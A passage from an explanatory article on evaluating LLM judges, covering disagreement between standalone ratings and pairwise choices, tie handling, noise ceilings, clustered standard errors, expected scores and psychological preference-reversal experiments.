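Ties account for 85% of the disagreement between GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and its choices, and about 76% of the human disagreement. In 29.7% of the model's pairs, the ratings were equal but the choice favoured one response. In 19.4%, the ratings differed but the choice was a tie. The ratings and the choice favoured opposite responses in only 8.9% of pairs. The 23% conflict rate from *TrustJudge* is comparable with GPT-3.5-Turbo's 58% only if both calculations treat ties the same way.

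The same tables give the other measures:

| Measure | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Strict agreement | 42.0% | 40.6% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 38.3% | 33.0% |
| Kappa | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Directional agreement | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement with rating ties as half | 55% | 59% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's strict agreement was less than four points above chance. The ratings predicted the direction of its choices to some extent, but someone using them to guess which response it preferred would have been right only 55% of the time.

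The choice prompt required GPT-3.5-Turbo to name one of the two responses, so it could not answer "equal". The researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded "equal" if the verdict flipped. The 47.1% therefore measures how often the order changed the verdict. Unsurprisingly, equal ratings did not predict these flips. The choice was "equal" for 48% of pairs with equal ratings and 46% of pairs with unequal ratings.

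The rating prompt told the model to think step by step, while the choice prompt told it to print only its answer. Some of the 58% may come from this difference in reasoning.

The human figure mixes the effect of format with ordinary disagreement between people, because thirteen people gave the ratings and another thirteen made the choices. It doesn't show that 59.4% of one person's ratings would conflict with their own choices.

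Disagreement was slightly lower for newer models, at 54% for a later version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and 50% for GPT-4, with a margin of error of about 4 points. All of these models are old now, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

The size of the rating gap was only weakly related to whether the ratings and choice agreed. When GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and choice each favoured one response, the average gap was 1.22 points if they favoured the same one and 1.12 if they didn't. Together with directional agreement of 62%, this implies a slope of roughly 0.4 per point on the 7-point scale. The human gaps differed more, at 1.58 and 1.28 points.

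Bansal and colleagues suggest that people weigh different qualities when they rate a single response than when they compare two. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, using the word "peeling". Raters gave one response an average of about 4 and the other about 2, mainly because the lower-rated one broke more of the task's rules. When other people compared the two, most chose the lower-rated response, and one called the higher-rated one "kind of boring". The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when comparing. A few examples can't show which pattern is more common.

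The researchers also collected joint ratings, in which annotators scored both responses in a pair together. Even though both formats asked for a number, the verdicts from joint ratings differed from those based on standalone ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons.

### When evaluation favours the training format

The format also affected which training method looked best. In addition to the human evaluations, Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to evaluate drafts that different scoring models had selected from sets of 64. One experiment used RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, as the scoring model. The figures below are win rates against a reference system on 553 instructions.

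| Training data for the scoring model | Evaluation by ratings | Evaluation by choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, as scores | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Ratings, converted to pairwise verdicts | 46% | 45% |
| Choices | 42.0% | 47.3% |

Training on ratings looked better when the evaluator rated responses, and training on choices looked better when it compared them. The middle row helps to explain why. Each scoring model still did better under its own format when the researchers converted the ratings into pairwise verdicts and trained both models in the same way. The advantage is therefore not fully explained by the usual difference in training method, in which a scoring model learns from ratings by predicting a number and from choices by predicting a winner.

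The effect was much smaller when the researchers used the selected drafts to train Alpaca-7B itself. Training on ratings then led by 1 point when evaluators rated single responses and trailed by 1.3 points when they chose between responses. With 553 instructions, differences that small could easily be noise. The evidence is stronger for selecting drafts, where the same pattern appeared with two types of scoring model and with both human and model evaluators.

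So better scores on a rating-based evaluation don't show that a system trained on ratings would win direct comparisons. A developer who cares about choices should evaluate the system with direct comparisons, even if it was trained on ratings.

### Correlation within prompts

Some studies report the correlation between the ratings and a numerical reference value for each response, such as a human score. This correlation can be very misleading if the study pools responses to different prompts.

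| Prompt | Response | Rating | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | B | 8 | 0.95 |
| 2 | C | 3 | 0.20 |
| 2 | D | 2 | 0.30 |

The pooled correlation is about 0.96, but the ratings put the wrong response first for both prompts. The correlation is high because both measures are much higher for the responses to prompt 1 than for those to prompt 2. The model never chooses between responses to different prompts, such as A and C, so this difference doesn't help to predict its choices.

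*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* deals with this by splitting each score into the average for its prompt and a deviation from that average. Responses to the same prompt share an average, so only the deviations can affect a choice between them. In the table, the rating deviations are +0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt, while the reference deviations are −0.025 and +0.025 for prompt 1 and −0.05 and +0.05 for prompt 2. The correlation between the rating and reference deviations is −0.95. The problem is milder in the paper's real data, where GPT-5's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with reference scores overall and 0.27 within prompts.

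Pooling can also understate how well the ratings predict the choices. Suppose the reference value is the share of comparisons that a response wins, and the model chooses A over B and C over D every time. The win rates are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the ratings put both pairs in the right order. The pooled correlation is only 0.16, because the average win rate is 50% for every prompt while the average rating differs widely between prompts. The correlation between deviations from the prompt averages is 1.

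An alternative is to calculate a correlation for each prompt and average the results. With two responses per prompt, each correlation can only be +1, −1 or undefined, so the deviations are more informative. A correlation is undefined when all the ratings for a prompt are equal, and studies often drop such prompts from the average, which can distort the result. Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of a machine translation metric into a few broad bands, which created ties mostly among translations of similar quality. The average correlation rose by a large margin because many of the hardest cases had dropped out. Any study that averages correlations should report how many prompts it excluded.

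### Uncertainty when pairs share a prompt

When a prompt has five responses, each response appears in four of the ten pairs. If the model rates one response a point too high, the rating gaps in all four of its pairs change. The ten pairs therefore provide less information than ten pairs from different prompts, and a standard error that treats them as independent will usually be too small.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for this with *clustered standard errors*. The calculation starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for how similar the results are within each group, which here means all the pairs from one prompt. If every prompt has the same number of pairs, the correction simplifies to:

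clustered standard error = ordinary standard error × √(1 + (pairs per prompt − 1) × correlation between pairs from the same prompt)

With 75% agreement on 200 unrelated pairs, the margin of error is 6 points. Suppose instead that the 200 pairs come from only 20 prompts, ten from each, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.2. The standard error is then √2.8 ≈ 1.67 times larger and the margin is 10 points, about the same as for 71 unrelated pairs. In Miller's examples from real evaluations, clustered standard errors were between 1.10 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. He advises reporting the number of groups alongside the number of questions.

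Repeated calls and duplicate rows added for convenience belong in the same group as the pair they repeat. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (2026) uses a logistic regression to predict which of several possible replies a person gave. It enters each pair in both directions, which doubles the number of rows without adding evidence, and clusters the standard errors by conversational context.

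For measures with no simple formula for a confidence interval, such as kappa or a within-prompt correlation, researchers can use a bootstrap. They draw as many prompts as the original study had, at random and with replacement, keep all the pairs from each prompt together, and recalculate the measure. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. Drawing individual pairs instead would repeat the mistake of treating them as independent.

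Clustering matters less in Bansal and colleagues' data because there are so many prompts. In roughly 9,700 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and choices each favoured one of the responses, and they favoured the same one 62% of the time. The margin of error is 1 percentage point if clustering is ignored. Even if clustering tripled that margin, agreement would be clearly above 50%.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual standard errors, including clustered ones, can be unreliable with fewer than a few hundred data points. It recommends a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy and estimates from the data how much the groups vary. For a study with only 20 prompts, this is a safer way to calculate an interval than the clustered formula, though adding prompts would improve the estimate more than either method.

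## Checking for tied scores and random variation

Ratings and choices can disagree even when the model prefers the same response throughout. On a coarse scale, a model can give two responses the same score even though it prefers one of them. It may also answer differently when asked the same question again. Researchers have to rule out both explanations before they treat a disagreement as a change of preference.

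Suppose a judge's underlying assessments of two responses are 3.6 and 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Both round to 4, so the ratings tie, but the judge may still choose the second response every time. Rounding also distorts the size of gaps. The gap between 3.4 and 3.6 is 0.2 and the gap between 2.6 and 4.4 is 1.8, but both pairs round to 3 and 4, a gap of 1.

Random variation can put two responses in the wrong order. Suppose their true average ratings are 0.4 points apart and repeated ratings of each have a standard deviation of 0.6, about what *The Coin Flip Judge?* found. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single rating of each response gives the wrong order about 32% of the time. Averaging five ratings of each reduces this to about 15%.

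### The noise ceiling

Choices also vary between repeats, which limits how well anything can predict them. If a model picks response A in 70% of repeats and B in the other 30%, the best fixed prediction is A, which is right 70% of the time. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*. If the model rates A higher than B, its ratings predict this pair as well as possible, even though they do not match its choice in 30% of repeats.

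The ceiling for a set of pairs is the average of the ceilings for the individual pairs. If the model always makes the same choice in 60 pairs and splits 70 to 30 in another 40, the ceiling is (60 × 100% + 40 × 70%)/100, or 88%. Ratings that predict 80% of the model's single choices are therefore 8 percentage points short of the best possible result.

The ceiling on accuracy is higher for majority verdicts than for single choices. If a model picks A 70% of the time, A will win the majority of 11 repeats about 92% of the time. A study that measures accuracy on majority verdicts should therefore use the ceiling for those verdicts.

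Using the most common answer's share of a few repeats as the ceiling gives an estimate that is too high. If a model chooses at random between two responses, the true ceiling is 50%, but the more common answer makes up 69% of five repeats on average. A better method is to find the most common answer in all but one of the repeats and check whether it matches the one left out. This tends to give a slightly low estimate, so the true ceiling is roughly between the two.

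Ratings can be as unstable as choices. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judges rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. The most consistent judges gave their own most common score 70–80% of the time, and some gave it only 40–50% of the time.

### Expected scores

Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tried to reduce conflicts by getting more information from each rating. Their *conflict ratio* is 100% minus strict agreement, so a tie in only one of the two measurements counts as a conflict.

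The researchers took 80 questions from MT-Bench and 500 from ArenaHard, two sets of test prompts for chat models. They collected responses from models ranging in strength from Alpaca-13B to GPT-4o and formed about 10,800 pairs. Each judge rated the responses from 1 to 5 and compared every pair in both orders. If the two verdicts differed, the researchers recorded a tie.

They also balanced the data so that every score level was equally common. Large differences in quality were therefore probably more common than in Bansal and colleagues' data, where one small model wrote every response. This may partly explain why Llama-3.1-70B's conflict ratio was 23%, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the earlier study.

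A judge normally reports one score, but it assigns a probability to every score it could have given. The *expected score* is the average of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities. In this table, response A is an example from the paper, a draft travel post about Hawaii, and response B is made up.

| Response | Probability of 2 | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Most likely score | Expected score |
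|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 62% | 38% | 3 | 3.38 |
| B | 30% | 60% | 10% | 3 | 2.80 |

The most likely score is 3 for both responses, so ordinary ratings would usually tie. The expected scores show that the judge leans towards 4 for A and towards 2 for B. If choices follow the logistic formula with a slope of 1, the gap of 0.58 between the expected scores predicts that the judge will choose A about 64% of the time.

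Wang and colleagues prove that two responses with the same most likely score can have different expected scores. Responses can also tie on expected score when their most likely scores differ. For example, a response that is equally likely to score 2 or 4 has an expected score of 3, the same as one that always scores 3.

Their method, TrustJudge, has the model give a score from 1 to 100, calculates the expected score from the probability of each possible score, and converts it to the original scale. The probabilities need to add up to 1, which can be done by dividing each one by their total. The formula in the paper instead takes exponentials of the probabilities. Used as written, it would pull scores towards the middle of the scale, turning A's 3.38 into 3.07. The accompanying text describes a conversion step that the formula leaves out, so the error may be only in the formula.

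The conflict ratio fell for all four of the main judges:

| Judge | Ordinary scores | G-Eval-style scores | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.65% | 29.50% | 29.15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

G-Eval is an older method that also weights scores by their probabilities but doesn't make the probabilities add up to 1. It accounts for most of the improvement. For Llama-3.1-70B, it would have produced 7.6 points of the 8.4-point reduction in the conflict ratio.

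The paper also appears to report the effect of each change separately. For Llama-3.1-70B, using normalised probabilities on the 5-point scale reduced conflict to 17.1%, and the 100-point scale reduced it to 17.9%. A researcher who can't get the probabilities may therefore still benefit from a finer scale.

Expected scores did not remove most of the conflict. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings and choices still disagreed on 14.9% of pairs, and GPT-4o's on 22.6%. Some of these conflicts may come from tied choices, which count as conflicts unless the expected scores are exactly equal, and they rarely are. The researchers suggest treating very small rating gaps as ties, which would remove some of the conflicts that involve tied choices. They don't report how many of the remaining conflicts involve ties and how many are opposite verdicts.

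TrustJudge also helped less in a test of three smaller judges on eight kinds of task. The average conflict ratio fell from 23.3% to 20.6%, and the ratio for maths rose slightly. Conflict was much higher when judges rated factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately on 120 questions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the ratio averaged 52.2% across the three qualities with ordinary scores and 41.5% with TrustJudge. This test used different responses, so the narrower criteria may not explain the higher conflict.

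### Finer scales and latent scores

Breaking ties only helps if the judge can tell which response is better. Girrbach and colleagues compared ratings on scales of 1–5 and 1–10 with preferences from GPT-4. Their figures imply these results for two of the judges:

| Judge and scale | Same preference as GPT-4 | Tied ratings | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
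| Llama 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

For Llama 70B, the finer scale added 11.1 points of agreement and 4.3 points of disagreement, so breaking the ties revealed real information. For InternLM2.5 20B, it added 17.4 points of agreement and 17.8 of disagreement, so the extra verdicts were no better than chance.

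Girrbach and colleagues also tested three *latent scores*, which come from a judge's internal signals instead of the score it writes. The first is the expected score. The second is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The third comes from a small classifier, called a probe, trained on the numbers the judge computes internally as it processes the text.

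Expected scores usually matched preferences more accurately than ordinary ratings from 1 to 10. Average accuracy on ten sets of preference data rose from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, but fell from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. A probe on Qwen3 14B reached 78%, so the model's activations contained information about the preferences that its score probabilities didn't reflect. The preferences came from people or GPT-4, so these results don't show whether latent scores predict a judge's own choices.

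A study should therefore check that expected scores roughly match the judge's ordinary ratings before relying on them. When the judge explains its reasoning before rating, expected scores also miss some of the variation, because the probabilities apply only to the one explanation it wrote. Averaging several ratings, each with a new explanation, includes that variation and doesn't require access to the probabilities.

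### Best-of-n selection with mostly tied ratings

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (March 2026), ties made ratings a poor way to select responses. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. Each prompt had four comparable responses from Llama models, and, according to the paper, GPT-5 rated each response alone from 0 to 100.

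The judge used only about 20 of the 101 available scores, and 66.5% of pairs tied. On 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score.

The study measures how useful a selection method is by its *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over random selection that it achieves. For example, if random picks average 0.70 in quality and the best responses average 0.80, a judge whose picks average 0.72 has a recovery of 20%. Selecting the top-rated of four responses had a recovery of 21.0%.

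GPT-5 then compared 7,000 pairs directly, with ties allowed:

| Method | Tied pairs | Accuracy without ties | Accuracy with ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Choices | 3.9% | 81.1% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the ratings tied but the reference labels favoured one response. The judge picked a winner in 97.9% of them, and its choices were 78.5% accurate. These choices weren't random, so the judge could distinguish between some responses that it had rated equally.

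The recovery figures are too high because 500 of the 7,000 pairs were controls that matched a normal response with a deliberately bad one. The large quality differences in these pairs have a large effect on recovery.

The source of the labels and ratings raises bigger doubts. The study takes its labels from an existing dataset but doesn't say who or what produced them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same dataset, with 5,000 Arena prompts and the same five kinds of response. Its labels are single ratings by GPT-5, not human judgements. The 78.5% accuracy may therefore measure how often GPT-5's choices match its own earlier ratings.

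It is also unclear whether GPT-5 gave the ratings that tied so often. The best-of-n study reports running GPT-5 at temperature zero, but Landesberg and Narayan say this setting wasn't available for GPT-5 when they ran their experiment. Their cheap ratings came from GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model. In a separate test in the best-of-n study, GPT-4.1-nano's ratings correlated with reference labels at 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, very close to the 0.47 and 0.27 in the main results, but their recovery was only 2%. GPT-5's ratings had a recovery of 79.8% in a pilot with 40 prompts.

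The paper states that GPT-5 both gave the ratings and made the choices. If GPT-4.1-nano gave the ratings instead, which is only a suspicion, some of the increase in recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% came from using a better model. The result still needs repeating with a clearly documented judge before anyone relies on the size of the increase.

Other tests suggest that coarse scores are only part of the problem. Rounding the ratings to 20 levels left the tie rate and recovery almost unchanged, but this shows little because the judge was already using only about 20 scores. In a more informative calculation that kept the noise fixed, recovery fell only slightly, from 57.6% on a continuous scale to 54.9% with 20 levels, but dropped to 40.8% with five.

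Averaging five ratings per response on 500 prompts reduced ties for the top score from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the errors remained after most of the ties were gone. Repeating ratings only for the top two responses when their scores were close achieved nearly the same accuracy, 51.0%, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

Selection by choices sometimes had lower recovery than selection by ratings. When judges compared all six pairs among four responses, recovery was 12.3% with choices and 26.2% with ratings for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6% and 79.8% for GPT-5 in the 40-prompt pilot.

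Ties may be less of a problem with newer judges. On 500 prompts, GPT-5.2's ratings tied in 24.8% of pairs, compared with 57.8% for GPT-4.1-mini, and had a recovery of 69.4%, compared with 43.6%. But if GPT-5 produced the labels, GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage because it comes from the same family of models.

### Whether disagreement gathers in close pairs

If rounding and random variation cause the disagreements, most disagreements should occur between responses of similar quality. The best-of-n study found this pattern when it compared choices with the reference labels. On pairs with tied ratings, the choices were 66.3% accurate when the labels were close and 94.1% when they were far apart. Similarly, when the ratings differed, the right response had the higher rating in 67.6% of pairs of comparable responses and 98.2% of pairs that included a deliberately bad one.

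These figures compare a judge with reference labels, so they are only indirect evidence about whether its ratings match its choices. Bansal and colleagues compared ratings and choices directly and found a much weaker pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo's average rating gap was nearly the same whether its choices contradicted or matched its ratings. Rounding and random variation probably don't explain all of the contradictions, although the study used one rating per response and gave different reasoning instructions for ratings and choices.

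Close pairs often matter little for an overall ranking, as *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues, but they matter more when someone has to choose between two good drafts.

### Separating noise from a real reversal

A pair of responses is a real reversal if the model reliably rates one higher but reliably chooses the other. The following procedure tests for real reversals in a study with five ratings per response and five forced choices in each presentation order.

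1. Average the five ratings of each response and recalculate agreement. Conflicts that disappear came from coarse or variable ratings.
2. Calculate the standard error of each rating gap. With five ratings per response, it is √((variance of A's ratings + variance of B's ratings)/5). Call the gap clear if it is at least 2.3 standard errors from zero.
3. Call the choice stable if the model picked the same response in at least nine of its ten forced choices. A response must win at least four times in each order to reach nine, so position lock cannot produce a stable choice.
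4. Classify each pair using the table below.
5. Collect new ratings and choices for every possible reversal, using both the original wording and a second one. Keep only the pairs that meet the same thresholds with both.

| Rating gap | Choice | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Stable, same response | Agreement |
| Clear | Stable, other response | Possible reversal |
| Clear | Unstable | The choices are too variable or depend on order |
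| Unclear | Stable | The ratings don't separate the responses |
| Unclear | Unstable | No reliable preference in either format |

Suppose response A gets ratings of 4.2, 4.0, 4.4, 4.1 and 4.3, and response B gets 3.5, 3.8, 3.6, 3.4 and 3.7. The averages are 4.2 and 3.6, a gap of 0.6, and each set has a variance of 0.025. The standard error of the gap is √(0.05/5) = 0.1, so the gap is six standard errors from zero. The pair is a possible reversal if the model chooses B in nine of ten comparisons, but if it chooses B in only six, the choices are too variable to tell.

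The repeat in step 5 is necessary because a large study will find some reversals by chance. Suppose a model makes a stable choice in each of 200 pairs, but its ratings of the two responses in each pair don't really differ. In about 2.5% of the pairs, or five, the ratings will clearly favor the response the model didn't choose. New ratings would probably eliminate all five reversals.

At temperature zero, all five ratings may be identical, which makes the standard error zero and any gap look clear. The study then needs several wordings of both the rating question and the choice question to measure how much the ratings and choices vary.

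For each row of the table, the study should report the number of pairs, the accuracy and the noise ceiling. It should also show the share of confirmed reversals for each size of rating gap. Reversals caused by noise should become rare as the gap grows. If reversals remain common among pairs with large gaps, the model is probably judging the responses differently in the two formats.

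## Testing whether seeing the alternatives changes the judgement

Some reversals persist despite repeated ratings, finer scales and new wordings. One possible cause is that seeing a competitor changes which features of a response affect the judgement. Another is that picking the better response is a different task from giving a score. Psychologists have designed experiments that separate these effects in people, and the same designs work for language models.

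### Preference reversals in people

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between paired bets and later to set a selling price for each bet on its own. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

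The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but they put a higher price on the riskier one in 88% of cases. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the riskier bet higher every time they chose the safer one. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because students chose the riskier bet but priced the safer one higher in only 3% of cases, and they reported equally strong preferences whether or not their choices and prices disagreed. When 14 other students played the bets for money, they still priced the riskier bet higher in 56% of the cases where they chose the safer one.

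Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price for a gamble by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, so the price depends mostly on the prize. People have no such starting point when they choose between gambles. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work, choices and ratings of attractiveness both depended mainly on the probabilities, while prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. Ratings may therefore predict choices better than prices do.

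This experiment changed both the number of bets people saw and the form of their answer. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the form of the answer the same and changed only whether people saw one option or both. He asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 on average for the new-looking one and $20 for the torn one. Students who saw both offered more for the torn one. The difference between the separate offers was not statistically significant (p = 0.1), but the reversal between the two formats was (p < 0.001).

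Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad. When they see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries, so they give that attribute more weight.

He then used this idea to predict a reversal. The students set a salary for a programmer who would use an unfamiliar language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. On a scale from 1 to 4, students rated their ability to judge the grades at 3.7 and the experience at 2.1. As predicted, the candidate with better grades got higher offers when each student saw only one candidate, and the more experienced candidate got higher offers when students saw both.

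### The three-condition test

A study can separate the two effects by collecting a language model's verdicts on the same pairs in three conditions, with the same criterion and settings in each.

| Condition | Responses in view | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone rating | One | A number |
| Joint rating | Both | A number for each |
| Pairwise choice | Both | A winner or a tie |

The model gives numbers in both standalone and joint ratings, so if its verdicts change between them, the presence of the alternative is probably the cause. A change between joint ratings and choices is probably due to choosing instead of giving numbers, since the model sees both responses in each case.

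Hsee describes an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White in which people judged settlements of a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, most chose $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour over $500 each. When they rated settlements one at a time, most rated the equal split higher. They did not rate the two settlements side by side, so the reversal could come from seeing both or from choosing instead of rating.

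Suppose a researcher takes 100 pairs of equally good responses, makes one response in each pair more assertive, and gets these results:

| Condition | Favours assertive | Favours plain | Tie | Lead for assertive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone rating | 9 | 5 | 86 | 4 |
| Joint rating | 34 | 10 | 56 | 24 |
| Pairwise choice | 62 | 30 | 8 | 32 |

The assertive response wins far more often in choices than in joint ratings, but so does the plain one, because choices produce fewer ties. The assertive response's lead, meaning its win rate minus the plain one's, is a better measure, since breaking ties at random would on average leave it unchanged. The lead grows by 20 points when the model rates the two responses together instead of separately, and by another 8 when it has to name a winner, so most of the change comes from seeing the alternative.

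Collecting joint ratings five times in each order would add 2,000 calls to the 200-pair protocol. Both orders are necessary because position bias can affect joint ratings as well as choices.

The test still has several confounds:

- **Noise.** The difference between standalone and joint ratings has to be larger than the difference between two batches of standalone ratings. Bansal and colleagues' comparison of the two kinds of rating needs the same check.
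- **Hidden choices.** A model that has to rate two responses in one reply may pick a winner first and then find numbers to match. Joint ratings would then agree with choices even if the form of the answer mattered. A researcher can reduce this risk by showing both responses but asking for a rating of only one.
- **Prompt length.** A joint prompt is longer and contains more to read. As a control, the researcher can show each response beside an equally long reply to an unrelated request. If this changes the ratings as much as the real competitor does, comparison isn't the cause.
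- **Use of the scale.** Seeing both responses may lead a model to rate them 3 and 8 instead of 5 and 6. The gap is larger but the order is the same, so the study should report changes in order separately from changes in the size of the gap.

### Irrelevant features in choices and ratings

Tripathi and colleagues tested whether irrelevant features of a response affect choices more than ratings. They recorded which of two answers to an MT-Bench question each judge preferred. They then had another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer and asked the judge again, counting a flip if the rewritten answer won.

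o3-mini rewrote the answers to add assertiveness, wordiness or flattery. For assertiveness, it was told to use an authoritative, confident and persuasive tone; for wordiness, dense, technical language at an expert's level; and for flattery, exceptional politeness, openness to other views and encouragement. The labels are slightly imprecise, because "wordy" answers were also more complex and "flattering" ones may have been polite without praising the user. All three prompts included an instruction to leave facts and figures unchanged, even when they were wrong.

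Choices flipped in about 35% of cases and ratings in about 9%. The average flip rates were almost the same for all three features (34.9% to 35.5% for choices and 9.0% to 9.7% for ratings). The table also shows how often each judge gave equal ratings or declared a tie in the separate formatting test, where both responses followed every instruction.

| Judge | Flips in ratings | Flips in choices | Equal ratings | Tied choices |
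|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones. All four judges are open models that are now old. The researchers left out GPT models, partly because GPT models had written or edited the texts and partly because they have a strong position bias.

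A flip may be justified. Some of the MT-Bench answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B, and a rewrite by o3-mini may have made them clearer as well as more assertive. Tone can also be a legitimate part of an answer's quality. Rewriting the losing answers in a neutral tone would show how many flips come from the rewriting itself.

The formatting test avoids this problem, because an assertive tone doesn't affect whether a response has exactly three paragraphs. The researchers created responses that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions and compared them with one that followed all three. Ratings and choices both usually identified the better response. Making the worse response more assertive hardly changed the ratings but made the choices much less accurate, especially when that response broke only one or two instructions.

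Some of this robustness may come from rounding. The judges' ratings were expected scores, which are rarely exactly equal, yet most of them tied, so the researchers presumably rounded them. Rounding could hide a small effect, such as an assertive tone raising a rating from 5.1 to 5.4. The 9% flip rate may be too low for the same reason, if the researchers rounded those ratings too.

The effect on choices could distort a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues ranked the models that had written the MT-Bench answers using Elo, a chess system that turns wins and losses into a ranking. When they made the answers from the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in the ranking based on choices but moved less in the one based on ratings.

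None of these experiments included joint ratings, so they can't show whether seeing the competitor or naming a winner made the choices more vulnerable. Another experiment by the same researchers gives more direct evidence about the competitor. Two Llama 3 models ranked sets of three responses before and after one response in each set was replaced. When the replaced response came last, the order of the other two reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When it came first, the figures were 17.0% and 13.5%. The form of the answer stayed the same, so the replacement may have changed how the models judged the other two. Some reversals would probably also occur if the models ranked an unchanged set twice.

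### Reasoning about each response separately

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found a similar weakness using 319 pairs designed to mislead a judge, taken from the LLMBar-Adversarial test set. In each pair, one response follows the user's instruction, while the other looks better but doesn't follow it. In one pair, the user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One response describes a robot vacuum cleaner, and the other lists self-driving cars, facial recognition, medical diagnosis and several more uses.

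GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the long list because it was more comprehensive. On the full set, its choices were only 36% accurate, so it usually picked the misleading response. Its ratings were 52% accurate.

Two of the researchers read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong choices and found that 64 correctly described the flaw in the chosen response. In those cases, the judge gave the flaw too little weight relative to the response's attractions.

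The researchers' remedy, PRePair, separates the assessment of each response from the choice:

1. The judge sees the instruction and the first response, and explains how good the response is.
2. It does the same for the second response, without seeing the first.
3. It sees both responses and both explanations, and picks a winner.

In the robot vacuum case, the separate explanation of the long list mentions that the user asked for a single example, and the judge then chooses the vacuum cleaner.

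To check that the layout of the explanations wasn't the cause, the researchers also had judges explain each response in the same format while seeing both responses. The table gives the accuracy of ratings, ordinary choices and choices with each kind of explanation.

| Judge | Ratings | Choices | Explanations with both in view | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% |
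| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% |

The last two columns come close to isolating the effect of seeing the alternative. In both, the judge explains each response and then chooses between them, and the main difference is whether it can see the other response while writing each explanation. Hiding the other response raised accuracy by 17 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 9 for GPT-4o-mini, but by only 2.5 for GPT-4 and not at all for GPT-4o.

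The advantage of ratings over ordinary choices also shrinks with stronger judges, from 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 2 points, or six pairs, for GPT-4o. The bias may therefore be small in current models, at least on these pairs. Tripathi and colleagues found no such improvement with size, but their largest judges were open models and they used a different test.

Jeong and colleagues report that PRePair improved the accuracy of choices by an average of 24.48% across six judges. That is a relative gain, equivalent to an average of about 11 percentage points. Even this may be too high, because the paper lists Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy without PRePair as 48.6% in one table and 61.4% in another. With the higher figure, the average gain would be 9 points.

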